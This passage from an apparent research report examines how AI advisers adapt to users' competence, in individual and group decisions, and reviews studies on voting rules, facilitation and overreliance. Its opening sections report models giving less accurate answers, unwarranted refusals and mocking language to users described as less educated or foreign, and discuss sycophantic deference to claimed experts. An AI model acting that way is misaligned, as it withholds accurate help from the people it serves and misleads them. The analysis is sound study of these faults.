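The third response became a concern in 2022, when Perez and colleagues told language models that a user was either very educated or very uneducated and then asked questions about common misconceptions. They called it "sandbagging" when a model gives less accurate answers to people who seem less educated.

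Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, note that the earlier work tested only models that weren't publicly available and gave no results for users the model knew nothing about. They tested GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude Opus and Meta's Llama 3-8B on 1,000 science questions and 817 questions about misconceptions, all multiple choice. Before each question, they put a short biography in which the user introduced themselves. One test used pairs of biographies that differed in education but had very similar language and the same hobbies.

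| Biography | Claude, science | Claude, misconceptions | GPT-4, science | GPT-4, misconceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.6% | 78.2% | 96.2% | 81.0% |
| American, more educated | 94.1% | 76.5% | 95.4% | 79.9% |
| American, less educated | 91.7% | 74.1% | 96.2% | 79.1% |
| Iranian, more educated | 94.8% | 77.4% | 96.0% | 80.4% |
| Iranian, less educated | 69.3% | 66.2% | 95.4% | 80.2% |

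Claude's science score was 25.5 points lower for the less educated Iranian user than for the more educated one. The gap between the two American users was only 2.4 points. GPT-4's answers did not differ significantly in this test, but with another set of less educated users, its science score fell from 96% to between 93% and 94%, a small but significant drop.

Llama 3's results are harder to interpret. Its science score fell from 88.7% to between 66% and 77% with all four biographies in the table, and it did almost as badly for the more educated American as for the less educated Iranian. With other biographies, it scored 89% to 91% for more educated users and 74% to 77% for less educated ones. That suggests education mattered, but the wording may also have played a part, because the researchers based those more educated biographies on real students' web pages and adapted the less educated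 ones from generated text.

Some of Claude's lower scores came from refusals, which the researchers did not count as correct. Averaged over the experiments, Claude refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users and 3.6% of questions with no biography. For example, it correctly answered a question about which kind of bomb releases the most heat, but told a less educated Russian villager that it wasn't comfortable discussing explosives. When the researchers read the refusals, they found condescending or mocking language in 43.7% of Claude's responses to less educated users and in less than 1% of those to more educated users.

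Claude may not always have interpreted the biography as a description of the user. The prompt contained only the biography and the question, and some replies read as if Claude were playing the person described. In one, it claimed in a rural American dialect never to have heard of amniotic eggs. Such confusion would still be a serious fault in a product, but clearer instructions might fix it. The confusion can't explain other replies. Claude told one user that a question seemed outside the experience of someone from a small village and that it didn't want to mislead them with a guess, although it gave other users the answer.

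Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest, following Perez and colleagues, that training on human ratings may be partly responsible. Raters who know little about a topic may prefer answers that confirm what they already believe, so a model could learn to give such answers to people who seem uninformed. Poole-Dayan and colleagues didn't test this explanation in their experiment.

The biographies were also caricatures, and few people mention their schooling and their love of fishing before asking about biology. But an assistant with memory could gather similar details over months and apply them to questions that don't mention them.

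All three models are several generations old, so these figures may not apply to current assistants. The test would be easy to repeat on a new model, because both sets of questions are public and the paper includes sample biographies. A better version would spread the clues over an ordinary conversation and make clear that the biography describes the user.

### Giving way to people who claim expertise

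An assistant can also make the opposite mistake and abandon a correct answer because the user claims to know better. This is a form of sycophancy, the tendency of language models to tell people what they want to hear. Poole-Dayan and colleagues cite earlier work in which models repeated users' mistakes, preferred users' answers whether or not they were true, and wrongly admitted errors when questioned.

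Credentials alone may not cause this problem. With the more educated users in the table, Claude and GPT-4 scored within 2 points of their scores with no biography. But those users never proposed an answer, so the models had no user's answer to defer to. Measuring the effect of a credential would require users to insist on the same wrong answer with and without claiming to be an expert.

Whether an assistant should defer to a user who claims expertise depends on how often such claims are true and how accurate the assistant is. Suppose a question has two possible answers, the assistant is right 80% of the time, and its errors are independent of the user's. A real expert who is right 90% of the time will be right in 69% of their disagreements with the assistant, while a user who falsely claims expertise and is right 70% of the time will be right in 37%. If half of the users who claim expertise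 are real experts, the user and the assistant are equally likely to be right when they disagree.

A more accurate assistant has less reason to defer, even to real experts. If it is right 95% of the time, the expert will be right in only 32% of their disagreements. The expert may have information the assistant lacks, so when a user claims a credential, the assistant has reason to ask what they have seen and to use more technical language, while still stating its disagreement.

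Language models can hold a position when their instructions require it. In the *Annie, Are You Okay?* experiment, GPT-5.4 had to argue for an assigned ranking of three companies' shares against people who often disagreed. It did so in all 240 conversations, according to another language model that read the transcripts. But the researchers had assigned the rankings without regard to merit, so this showed persistence rather than good judgement. An assistant needs to keep its answer when it has good reasons and change it when the user gives better ones.

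Developers may have a commercial reason to avoid contradicting people who claim expertise. In the Copilot conversations, the assistant's replies seemed to underestimate the user's expertise in 4.2% of cases and overestimate it in 57.4%. Users were less satisfied when their expertise was underestimated. Training an assistant to satisfy users could therefore lead it to overestimate their knowledge.

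### When the advice stays the same

Personalisation can be harmful even when the recommendation stays the same. *Annie, Are You Okay?*, published in September 2026, tested this with 240 Americans who had invested in shares. Participants ranked three anonymous pharmaceutical companies as long-term investments, discussed them with an AI and ranked them again. The information about the companies was real and supported more than one sensible ranking.

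The researchers varied two kinds of personalisation independently. Style-based personalisation matched the AI's tone to the participant's personality, for example by using more exclamation marks with extraverts. Context-based personalisation connected the argument to the participant's life, including their work, income, household and values. The AI had the same facts about the companies and followed the same sequence of arguments in every group.

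| | Changed their ranking without it | Changed their ranking with it |
|---|---|---|
| Style-based personalisation | 40.8% | 53.3% |
| Context-based personalisation | 35.0% | 59.2% |

The effect of context was highly significant, and these participants also moved further towards the AI's ranking. The effect of style was not significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested, though the experiment doesn't rule out a modest effect.

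People who received context-based personalisation felt more influenced by the AI, but they did not rate its advice as more correct or trust it significantly more. Their stated likelihood of investing in the company the AI favoured also did not rise more than other people's. The effect on their rankings may therefore overstate the effect on how they would have invested their money.

The AI tailored its arguments to people's circumstances and values, not to their competence. Education did affect its explanations, including how many numbers it used, but the experiment can't separate this from everything else in the profile. The researchers found no reliable evidence that context-based personalisation had a stronger effect on less experienced investors.

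Still, the result matters for an assistant that adapts to expertise, because better-tailored arguments may make people accept more advice, both good and bad. Suppose that, on questions with two possible answers, tailoring raises the acceptance rate by 24 percentage points, about the size of the difference in the table. Users will then make about 12 more correct decisions per 100 disagreements with the assistant if it is right in 75% of them, but about 5 fewer if it is right in 40%.

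### Questioning how the decision is made

AI developers publish documents describing how their assistants should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, proposes text for such documents. The draft focuses more on the decision than on the person making it. Under this draft, when a decision is unusually important, the assistant should ask whether the user's approach fits the stakes. The user may be deciding too quickly, alone or with too little information.

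In one of Forethought's examples, a senior executive at an AI company is about to meet several teams that all want more computing power, and asks an AI assistant how to divide it. In the suggested reply, the assistant asks whether such an important decision should depend on who argues best in a meeting. When the executive says there is no time for a longer process, the assistant recommends an allocation and suggests telling the teams that the process needs to be reconsidered.

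A competence profile might not have helped here. The executive probably knows far more than most people about running an AI company, so an assistant relying on that profile would have had little reason to question the process. In another example, the head of an AI company has to decide whether to pause development after worrying test results. The assistant points out that people in this position tend to believe their own company is safer than its rivals, a bias that expertise doesn't remove.

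The evidence for this approach is thin. The author spent a couple of days on the draft and calls the conclusions very tentative. They compared their own ideal replies with those of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which mostly gave detailed analysis and rarely questioned the process. They did not test with users whether the ideal replies led to better decisions.

For some purposes, an assistant can use the stakes of a decision instead of a profile of the user's expertise. If experts overlook something important in 2% of decisions and novices in 20%, a one-minute question about the process that catches half of all oversights would catch one in 1% of experts' decisions and 10% of novices'.

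| Cost of an oversight | Expected saving for an expert | Expected saving for a novice | Who should get the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 6 minutes | 60 minutes | Both |
| 30 minutes | 18 seconds | 3 minutes | The novice |
| 5 minutes | 3 seconds | 30 seconds | Neither |

The assistant needs to know how expert the user is only in the middle row. When the stakes are high enough, it should question experts too, so misjudging a user's expertise does no harm.

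However, questioning the process doesn't settle what to do when the user and the assistant disagree about the answer, or how technical the explanation should be. Under Forethought's draft, the assistant should also judge how receptive the user is likely to be, and hold back if they would find its questions preachy or frustrating. It may then hold back from the people who most need those questions.

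The assistant can rely less on a profile by asking about the decision itself, such as which options the user has ruled out and why. The reply helps with the decision and shows how well the user understands it. It concerns the case at hand, which a credential does not, and it can't carry an old impression of the user into a new subject, as a remembered biography can.

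## Groups as decision makers

Hiring committees, juries and panels of doctors decide as groups, so an AI that fits its advice to a group needs an estimate of the group's competence. Competence could mean how accurate the members are individually, how accurate their combined vote would be under a given voting rule, or how often the group has actually been right, and these measures can be very different.

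Suppose three doctors are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently. If they vote, the majority will be right 78.4% of the time. If the same doctors always go along with the most senior of them, the group will be right only 70% of the time.

No voting rule can help a group whose members all prefer the wrong option. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025), groups of five chose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. With one point added for each favourable fact and one subtracted for each unfavourable fact, the best city, Eldoron, scored 6 and the runner-up, Myloria, scored 2. But each person saw only some of the facts, and on those facts Myloria scored 3 and Eldoron 1 or 2. In an immediate vote, all five members would probably have chosen Myloria, so weighting their votes differently would not have changed the result.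 After ten minutes of discussion, 31% of the groups that had no help chose Eldoron. On this question, the members' individual competence was probably close to zero and the group's was 31%, although together they had all the facts they needed.

An aid should compare its accuracy with the group's record to decide whether to advise the group, because that record reflects how the members work together. But a panel that decides 100 cases a year would need more than three years to reach the 323 cases that a 5-point margin of error requires, and its members might change by then. Individual records are easier to collect if the members also decide cases alone. But to predict the group's accuracy from these records, the designer also has to know how the group combines its members' views and how often the members make the same mistakes.

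### Counting and weighting votes

The classic result about group accuracy is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It assumes that a question has two possible answers, one of them right, and that the group decides by majority vote. Each member votes for the right answer with the same probability *p*, independently of the others. If the number of members, *n*, is odd, the majority is right with probability:

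sum over all *k* from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n* of [C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*)]

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* members out of *n*. If *p* is above 50%, the majority's accuracy rises toward 100% as the group grows. If *p* is below 50%, adding members makes the majority less accurate.

| Each member's accuracy | 3 members | 11 members | 21 members |
|---|---|---|---|
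| 70% | 78% | 92% | 97% |
| 60% | 65% | 75% | 83% |
| 40% | 35% | 25% | 17% |

Members of real groups are rarely equally competent. *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (Nitzan and Paroush, 1982) considers groups whose members share a goal but may differ in ability, such as a firm's three department heads. According to *Ranking of weighted majority rules*, Nitzan and Paroush proved that the best rule is always a weighted vote, in which each member's weight is ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), where *p* is that member's probability of being right. The same formula applies when a system combines one person's answer with a machine's.

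If the three department heads are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time, their weights are 2.20, 0.41 and 0.41. The first outweighs the other two together, so the first should decide alone, which makes the group right 90% of the time. With equal votes, it would be right only 79.2% of the time.

Suppose two people are each right 70% of the time and a machine is right 80% of the time. The people's log-odds weights add up to 1.69, more than the machine's 1.39, so they should outvote it when they agree. A simple majority of the three is right 82.6% of the time, compared with 80% for the machine alone. The machine should decide alone only if its accuracy is above about 84.5%.

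In a group of three whose members are all better than chance, the best rule is either an equal vote or letting the most competent member decide, so rough estimates of competence are often enough to choose between them. Larger groups have more possible rules. *Conditions for the optimality of simple majority decisions in pairwise choice situations* shows when the best rule is an equal vote among all members, and when it is an equal vote among only the most competent.

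Very short records can still cause serious errors. Someone who gets their first 10 cases right has a recorded accuracy of 100%, which gives them an infinite weight and lets them overrule everyone else. Shrinkage prevents this by adding hypothetical cases to the record. Adding 20 at an average accuracy of 70% lowers the estimate to 80% and the weight to 1.39.

### When members make the same mistakes

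Suppose the two people in the last example trained together and always give the same answer. If the system still counts them as two votes, they outvote the machine in every disagreement, and accuracy falls from 82.6% to 70%. A system that accounted for their shared errors would count them as one vote, follow the machine and be right 80% of the time.

Much weaker dependence can also remove the benefit of voting. If the two people give a shared answer on a proportion *r* of cases and answer independently on the rest, the majority's accuracy is:

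*r* × 70% + (1 − *r*) × 82.6%

This drops below the machine's 80% when *r* is above about 0.21. In this model, *r* is also the correlation between the two people's errors. A correlation of 0.21 between two colleagues' errors would not be surprising, since even the correlation between the errors of human raters and an AI model was 0.41 in Shi et al.

An aid for groups therefore has to estimate dependence as well as competence. Given two people's accuracy, it can estimate their dependence from how often they agree. Two people who are each 70% accurate agree on 58% of cases if they are independent, and on about 67% if their *r* is 0.21. Telling these two rates apart takes more than 100 shared cases, and a group of ten contains 45 pairs. Nitzan and Paroush's *The significance of independent decisions* also studies dependent votes and identifies the best rule for the special case of total interdependence.

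Making the group larger doesn't solve the problem. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) argue in *Jury Theorems* that the assumptions that voters are independent and that they are competent are in fundamental tension. Suppose the main witness is misleading in 10% of trials. Each juror is right 25% of the time in those trials and 75% of the time in the others, or 70% overall. Across all trials, the jurors' votes are not independent, because a misleading witness makes them all more likely to be wrong. In trials with a misleading witness, their votes may be independent, but each juror is then worse than chance, so even an enormous jury would be right in only 90% of all trials.

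### How groups use their members' expertise

People in a group can try to weight opinions themselves by saying how confident they are. *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* describes a 2010 experiment in which Bahrami and colleagues tested this. Each member of a pair privately judged which of two brief displays contained an odd item. If the two disagreed, they discussed the case and gave a joint answer.

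Pairs did better than their stronger member when both members had similar sensitivity, meaning a similar ability to detect small differences. *A new measure of group decision-making efficiency* reports that a pair benefited only if the weaker member was at least 40% as sensitive as the stronger one.

The proposed explanation is that people communicate only their confidence, which depends both on what they saw and on how reliable their perception is. A partner can't tell these apart. In the standard model of this process, the sensitivity of a pair that shares confidence is:

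(*s*₁ + *s*₂) / √2

Here *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the two people's individual sensitivities. A pair that also knew how reliable each member was could reach a sensitivity of √(*s*₁² + *s*₂²), which is never lower than the stronger member's own.

| Weaker member, relative to the stronger | Pair sharing confidence | Pair that also knows each member's reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 141% | 141% |
| 40% | 99% | 108% |
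| 20% | 85% | 102% |

The percentages are relative to the stronger member's sensitivity. An aid with both members' records could give the pair the information it lacks. This would matter most for unequal pairs, though their gain over following the stronger member is small.

According to *Making better decisions in groups*, members of small groups tend to give everyone's opinion the same weight, even when their abilities differ. Mahmoodi and colleagues studied this tendency, called equality bias, in pairs in 2015. The review suggests that it may help people avoid conflict or share responsibility for difficult decisions. Group members also tend to match each other's expressed confidence, so an aid that uses their confidence as evidence should collect it before they talk.

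A group that gives each opinion the right weight can still choose badly if members keep important facts to themselves. Researchers study this with hidden-profile tasks, such as the choice between Eldoron and Myloria, in which a group can find the best option only by combining what its members know. Groups usually spend too much time on facts everyone already has. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) lists three reasons: there may be too much information to track, quieter members may not speak, and the group may settle on an early favourite.

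Groups can also fail to use facts they have discussed. In Alsobay and colleagues' experiment, 60% of the groups without help would have chosen Eldoron if they had added up the facts they mentioned, but only 31% chose it. Across all groups, the choice between the two cities was almost twice as strongly related to the score of the facts mentioned about Myloria as to the score of those about Eldoron. An aid that gets people to share more facts may therefore not change their decision.

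### Drawing out what members know

Alsobay and colleagues tested this with 281 groups. About a quarter had GPT-4o as a facilitator, and the others had either a human facilitator, a single written reminder to share information, or no help. GPT-4o had no information about the cities. It messaged the group every 90 seconds, often asking a quiet member by name to contribute.

Groups with GPT-4o mentioned about 3 more of the 30 facts than groups without help. Every member contributed at least one new fact in 61% of the groups with GPT-4o, compared with 39% of the groups without help. But only 23% of the groups with GPT-4o chose Eldoron, which is 8 points lower than the groups without help, with a margin of error of about 15 points. The experiment therefore doesn't show that facilitation did harm, but it makes a large benefit unlikely.

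Córdova and colleagues got a much better result with 138 groups of three people choosing among three job candidates. After each message in the discussion, GPT-5 scored how useful it would be to summarise the discussion, encourage a quiet member to speak, or argue for another candidate. It intervened only if one of these scored above 70 out of 100. Like the facilitator in the earlier experiment, it wasn't told the candidates' qualities or which one was best.

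| | Groups that unanimously chose the best candidate | Private facts shared about that candidate, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| No facilitator | 32.6% | 1.7 |
| Private messages to each member | 56.5% | 1.9 |
| Messages to the whole group | 56.5% | 2.3 |

Both kinds of facilitation significantly raised the share of groups that chose correctly, but only messages to the whole group significantly increased the number of private facts shared. Some of the improvement may reflect greater agreement rather than better judgement. A group counted as right only if all three members voted for the best candidate, and the odds of a unanimous vote were more than four times as high with a facilitator. If facilitation persuaded the one dissenter in a group that already had a correct majority, the group would go from wrong to right under this measure, even though a majority vote would have been correct either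 way.

The task was also easier in one respect, because each member's information favoured a different candidate. Someone in every group therefore started with a reason to support the right one, whereas in the choice of cities everyone started out favouring the same wrong answer. The experiments also used different models and different rules for when to intervene, so it isn't clear which difference mattered most.

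People who received private messages rated the facilitator lower on seven of eight questions, and some disliked that other members saw different messages. This is a problem for an aid that fits its advice to each member. Such an aid could show everyone the same messages but still use individual profiles to decide whom to ask about what. Neither experiment tested this, because both facilitators responded only to the discussion and had no information about members' past performance.

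### Arguing the other side

An aid can also act as a devil's advocate by challenging a view whether or not it is wrong. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil’s Advocate* with 350 people in 120 groups, mostly of three. The groups received recommendations from an AI and predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. The researchers had left Black defendants with relatively few prior crimes out of the AI's training data. On the test cases, the AI was right 37.5% of the time for such defendants and 62.5% of the time for others.

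A separate language model, GPT-3.5, argued against either the AI's recommendation or the group's initial majority. It either asked a few critical questions at the start or took part throughout the discussion. Of these four versions, only the one that argued against the AI's recommendation throughout the discussion significantly improved accuracy. It raised accuracy by 0.135 standard deviations, or about 7 percentage points on a case that 60% of groups get right.

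This is weak evidence, because the result was only just significant (*p* = 0.047) and the researchers tested four versions. The benefit also appeared mainly on the kinds of cases the AI had been trained on, and no version significantly reduced how often groups accepted wrong recommendations. People in the most accurate condition rated their own performance lowest on average and were among the least satisfied with their teammates' contributions. A designer who chose between versions by asking users how well they had done might therefore reject this one first.

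Arguing against the majority had no detectable effect. It also calls for caution, because a group's agreement can be good evidence that the group is right. If three people with 70% accuracy make their mistakes independently, they are right 93% of the time when they all agree, but the majority is right only 70% of the time when they split two to one. A devil's advocate that steps in whenever such a group agrees quickly will mostly challenge correct decisions. If the three always make the same mistakes, they are right only 70% of the time when they agree, so a challenge is more useful. The aid therefore needs an estimate of how much the members' mistakes overlap before it can determine whether to challenge their agreement.

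In groups where some members have more power than others, an AI devil's advocate may also help those with less power feel less alone in disagreeing. One junior participant in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) said it did, but another doubted that it was worth the effort, and its effect on decisions seemed subtle.

*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) compared two ways an AI could support a dissenter. The atmosphere in the group improved when the AI produced its own arguments against the majority, but participants often felt less safe to speak and less satisfied when it paraphrased the dissenter's messages to hide who wrote them.

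### Combining several people and several models

An aid can avoid the problems of discussion by collecting separate answers and combining them. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, did this with 40,762 diagnoses that physicians had given for 2,133 written cases, along with diagnoses from five language models. Each physician or model gave one or more diagnoses, with the most likely first. A diagnosis in position *k* on a list received a score of:

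weight of the source × 1/*k*

The system added up the scores for each diagnosis across all the lists. Suppose a model with a weight of 1 lists pneumonia first and a blood clot second, while a physician with a weight of 0.8 lists the blood clot first. Pneumonia scores 1, and the blood clot scores 0.5 from the model and 0.8 from the physician, for a total of 1.3, so the blood clot ranks first. With more than two possible answers, a physician can correct a model that has a higher weight.

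The weights came from a separate set of cases. A source gained weight when it was right and others were wrong, and it gained more when more of them were wrong. If only one of five sources was right, its weight rose by 0.8, but if all five were right, no weight changed. This method rewarded both competence and independence. Many physicians had diagnosed only a few cases, so the researchers gave all physicians one shared weight instead of building individual profiles.

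The five models together were more accurate than 85% of the physicians, but adding physicians still improved the results. When a model missed the correct diagnosis, an individual physician listed it in 30% to 38% of cases, depending on the model, and a group of five physicians listed it in 55% to 65%. The models agreed with each other more than they agreed with physicians, especially when the models were wrong, so an aid should not treat five models as five independent opinions.

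Zöller and colleagues used models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and physicians may have less to add to newer models. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, a later Anthropic model, on 40 cases. It counted a group of physicians as correct on a case if most of them diagnosed it correctly.

| Cases diagnosed correctly, out of 40 | Before AI help | After AI help |
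|---|---|---|
| Physicians with intermediate experience | 16 | 27 |
| Senior physicians | 23 | 33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone | 36 | |

Before they had help, neither group of physicians was right on any case that Claude got wrong. This was a small test on rare diseases, where a model's broad knowledge is especially useful, so physicians may still have something to add in other areas. But a hospital should measure how its own doctors' errors overlap with its current model's before assuming that a mixed group will do better.

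Overlap in mistakes also affects whom an aid should recommend consulting. Suppose a person who is right 70% of the time works with a machine that is right 80% of the time, and they can ask one of two colleagues for a deciding vote. One is right 80% of the time but always makes the same mistakes as the machine. The other is right only 70% of the time but makes mistakes independently. The group will be right 80% of the time with the first colleague and 82.6% with the second, so the less accurate colleague is the better choice.

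### Recommending a different procedure

Sometimes a group needs a better way to decide more than it needs another opinion. If three radiologists are reading the same image, an AI aid could ask them to answer separately before they talk, so that nobody just repeats the first opinion. If each person has different information, as in the hidden-profile tasks, they need to share it before they vote. Asking for facts before preferences might also make the group less likely to settle on a favourite too early.

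A group's voting procedure can determine its decision even when nobody changes their mind. Suppose three managers will hire a candidate only if she is both skilled and reliable. The first thinks she is both, the second only skilled, and the third only reliable. If they vote on each quality separately, she passes both votes by two to one and gets the job. If they vote directly on whether to hire her, she loses by two to one.

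Neither procedure is always more accurate. If each manager judges each quality correctly 80% of the time, independently, they will accept about 80% of applicants who have both qualities if they vote on each quality separately, compared with 70% if they take a single vote. But with separate votes they will also accept about 9% of applicants who have only one quality, compared with 7% with a single vote. The procedure an aid recommends should therefore depend on how bad it is to reject a good applicant compared with hiring a poor one.

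### Equal votes and unequal competence

Weighting votes by competence conflicts with the principle that members of a group should have an equal say. According to May's theorem in social choice theory, when there are two options, majority voting is the only rule that treats all voters alike, favours neither option, never makes an option do worse because it gains a vote, and lets one extra vote break a tie. Weighting votes by competence violates the first of these conditions.

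In a book chapter also called *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann explain that such theorems assume there is an objectively correct answer and are used to judge democracy by its outcomes. On a purely procedural view, only the fairness of the process matters, so greater accuracy can't make up for unequal votes. John Stuart Mill disagreed, and in 1861 he proposed giving educated citizens extra votes.

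The case for equal votes is strongest when people are deciding what they want, such as whether their town should build a park or a car park. There may be no correct answer against which to measure anyone's competence. The case is weaker for a panel of doctors making a diagnosis, because getting it right matters more to the patient than an equal vote matters to any doctor. Juries are harder to classify. The defendant is either guilty or not, but people may accept the verdict partly because ordinary citizens reached it as equals.

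How much accuracy a group loses by giving members equal votes depends on how much their individual accuracies differ. If three members are right 80%, 70% and 70% of the time, equal votes are the best rule. If they are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time, equal votes make the group almost 11 percentage points less accurate than it would be under the best rule.

An aid could reduce this loss of accuracy without changing the weight of anyone's vote by telling the group who has the best record on similar cases. If the two weaker members then chose to follow the strongest, the group would be as accurate as with weighted votes, and either of them could still refuse. But the weaker members might stop mentioning facts that only they know. The aid could ask everyone for their information before showing the records, though none of these experiments tested that order.

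## Deference, overreliance and loss of skill

A junior doctor who follows the best available source of advice, whether a colleague or a decision aid, will often decide better than she would alone. She is deferring if she accepts the advice because of its source, without checking it against the case. A designer who encourages deference needs to know how often people follow wrong advice, and how months of following advice affect their own skill.

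### Scoring reliance

Researchers usually measure reliance by having people decide a case, showing them the AI's advice and letting them change their decision. They can then classify each decision as one of four outcomes using a scheme by Schemmer and colleagues, which *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) uses.

| First decision | Advice | Person keeps their decision | Person switches to the advice |
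|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Correct self-reliance | Overreliance |
| Wrong | Right | Underreliance | Correct AI reliance |

Two ratios summarise the results:

relative self-reliance = correct self-reliance / (correct self-reliance + overreliance)

relative AI reliance = correct AI reliance / (correct AI reliance + underreliance)

Someone who always recognises good and bad advice scores 100% on both.

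The scheme leaves out cases where the first decision and the advice agree. If a doctor diagnoses flu and the aid then suggests flu, she will keep her diagnosis whether she trusts the aid completely or ignores it. The scheme also omits cases where the first decision and the advice are both wrong in different ways, which can happen when there are three or more possible answers.

The ratios don't show how many cases each is based on. Suppose that on questions with two possible answers, a person is right 70% of the time and an aid 80%, and their errors are independent. In 100 cases, both are right in 56, only the person in 14 and only the aid in 24. Someone with 90% self-reliance and 50% AI reliance will get about 81 right, while someone with those figures reversed will get about 85, because the aid is right in most of the disagreements.

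*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that accounted for whether the advice was right when measuring reliance. Twenty of them used novices, so they provide little evidence about experts. Twenty also let people decide before seeing the advice. Many AI aids in practical use show their answer immediately, and people who never form their own view may accept more wrong advice than these experiments suggest.

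### Weak users and bad advice

Fitting advice to competence leads to a difficulty, which we can set out as an argument:

1. The less competent people are, the more they gain from following good advice.
2. The less competent people are, the less able they are to notice bad advice.
3. An aid that fits its advice to competence will urge its weakest users to follow it.
4. It therefore removes the human check where its own errors do the most harm.

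Less accurate users would gain more from always following a good aid, since the gain is the aid's accuracy minus their own. But people don't always follow it, and the evidence on who gains from having an aid is mixed. Less able people gained most in Riedl and Weidmann's reasoning tasks, while low performers did worse with one in the Kenyan business experiment.

Some arithmetic also supports the claim about noticing bad advice. If a question has two possible answers, a person will disagree with wrong advice only when they would have answered correctly on their own. The table compares two users of an aid that is right 85% of the time, again assuming independent errors.

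| | User with 55% competence | User with 90% competence |
|---|---|---|
| Disagrees with wrong advice | 55% | 90% |
| Disagrees with right advice | 45% | 10% |
| Chance that the aid is wrong when they disagree | 18% | 61% |

The weaker user is worse at noticing bad advice. But this makes the conclusion less alarming, because a check that is wrong 82% of the time is little use. If the weaker user always followed the aid, they would be right 30 percentage points more often.

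Weak users' decisions also give little sign that an aid has stopped working. Suppose a hospital buys a new scanner and the aid's accuracy on the scanner's images falls to 50%. The weaker user's rate of disagreement with the aid would rise from 46.5% to 50%, and the stronger user's from 22% to 50%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level, the hospital would need about 1,600 decisions by weak users or about 20 by strong ones.

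The argument is more worrying when an aid is much worse than its users on a type of case that nobody has measured. If the aid were right only 20% of the time on a rare disease, following it would lower the weaker user's accuracy on that disease by 35 percentage points. The hospital would need some other check, such as auditing a random sample of cases or having a few strong users decide independently.

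Experiments only partly support the idea that weak users are the ones who overrely. In the tutoring study by Chen and colleagues, the people recruited online followed more wrong advice than the trained tutors, but the two groups were about equally accurate without the AI, so the difference doesn't show that weaker users overrely more.

| Wrong answers | Tutors alone | Tutors shown the AI's answer | Online group alone | Online group shown the AI's answer |
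|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was wrong | 52% | 66% | 54% | 76% |
| When the AI was right | 25% | 21% | 22% | 13% |

Chen and colleagues count every wrong answer in the top row, where the AI was wrong, as overreliance if the person had seen the AI's answer. This overstates overreliance, because people got about half of these cases wrong without the AI. In these cases, the AI's answer seems to have misled the tutors on about 30% of the answers they would otherwise have got right, and the online group on about 47%. When the AI was right, its answer corrected about 18% of the tutors' mistakes and 40% of the online group's.

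The online group was therefore more willing to follow advice of either kind, which is a difference in behaviour rather than competence. The tutors' training may have made them more confident, but they were also much younger, with an average age of 22 compared with 39 for the online group. The experiment was designed so that the AI was right on the first five cases, which may have encouraged both groups to trust it.

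Lay people may have particular trouble when an AI's errors match their own. Von Felten and colleagues had 46 people diagnose colds, flu and dengue fever with help from an AI. One version was trained on balanced data and another on data with too many dengue cases. People tend to give too little weight to how rare a disease is, and the unbalanced version reinforced this mistake. With the balanced version, participants got better over time at relying on the AI when it was right and not when it was wrong, but the unbalanced version disrupted this learning.

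Explanations often make people accept more AI advice, whether it is right or wrong, so they may not help weak users notice bad advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people overrode wrong advice 40% of the time without an explanation and 38% with one, a difference that was not significant. Explanations made people follow more advice, with no sign that this effect depended on whether the advice was right. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations with examples raised relative AI reliance compared with explanations that listed important features, but lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation.

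Experts can also rely too much on AI. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, cite an experiment in which physicians became significantly worse at detecting breast cancer on mammograms when they expected AI support. A wrong recommendation can do more harm to strong users, because they would have been right more often without it. If people give up 30% of their right answers when the AI is wrong, accuracy on those cases falls by 27 percentage points for someone who would be right 90% of the time unaided, and by about 17 for someone who would be right 55% of the time. A designer who protects only novices from overreliance may therefore miss much of the harm.

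### Telling people how competent they are

An aid could tell people their estimated competence and let them decide how much advice to accept. The two nearest experiments did not tell people how competent they were in general. In *Who Should I Trust*, some people ignored the estimates they saw, and He and colleagues' tutorial had no significant effect on accuracy overall.

Takayanagi and colleagues' data allow a rough estimate of how a score might affect decisions if it changed people's confidence. People with low confidence accepted 13 percentage points more of the AI's right answers than people with high confidence, and 22 points more of its wrong ones. Suppose an aid is right 75% of the time. When it disagrees with someone who is right 60% of the time, the aid will be right in two thirds of cases, so lowering that person's confidence would produce only about 1.4 more right decisions per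 100 disagreements. When it disagrees with someone who is right 90% of the time, the aid will be right in only a quarter of cases, so raising that person's confidence would produce about 13 more right decisions per 100 disagreements.

Telling users how skilled they are could therefore be much more useful for strong users than for weak ones. This assumes that confidence caused the difference in acceptance and that people believe the score. Weak users who overestimate themselves may have the most reason to dispute it.

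An overall score could mislead even someone who believes it, because they may be better than the aid on some kinds of case and worse on others, as Alice is in the worked example. Errors in the score will also distort people's confidence. Showing the uncertainty would help, but with a short record the range is too wide for anyone to judge whether to overrule the aid. It might be better to wait to show the score until there is enough data to make it useful.

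### When the aid overrates its user

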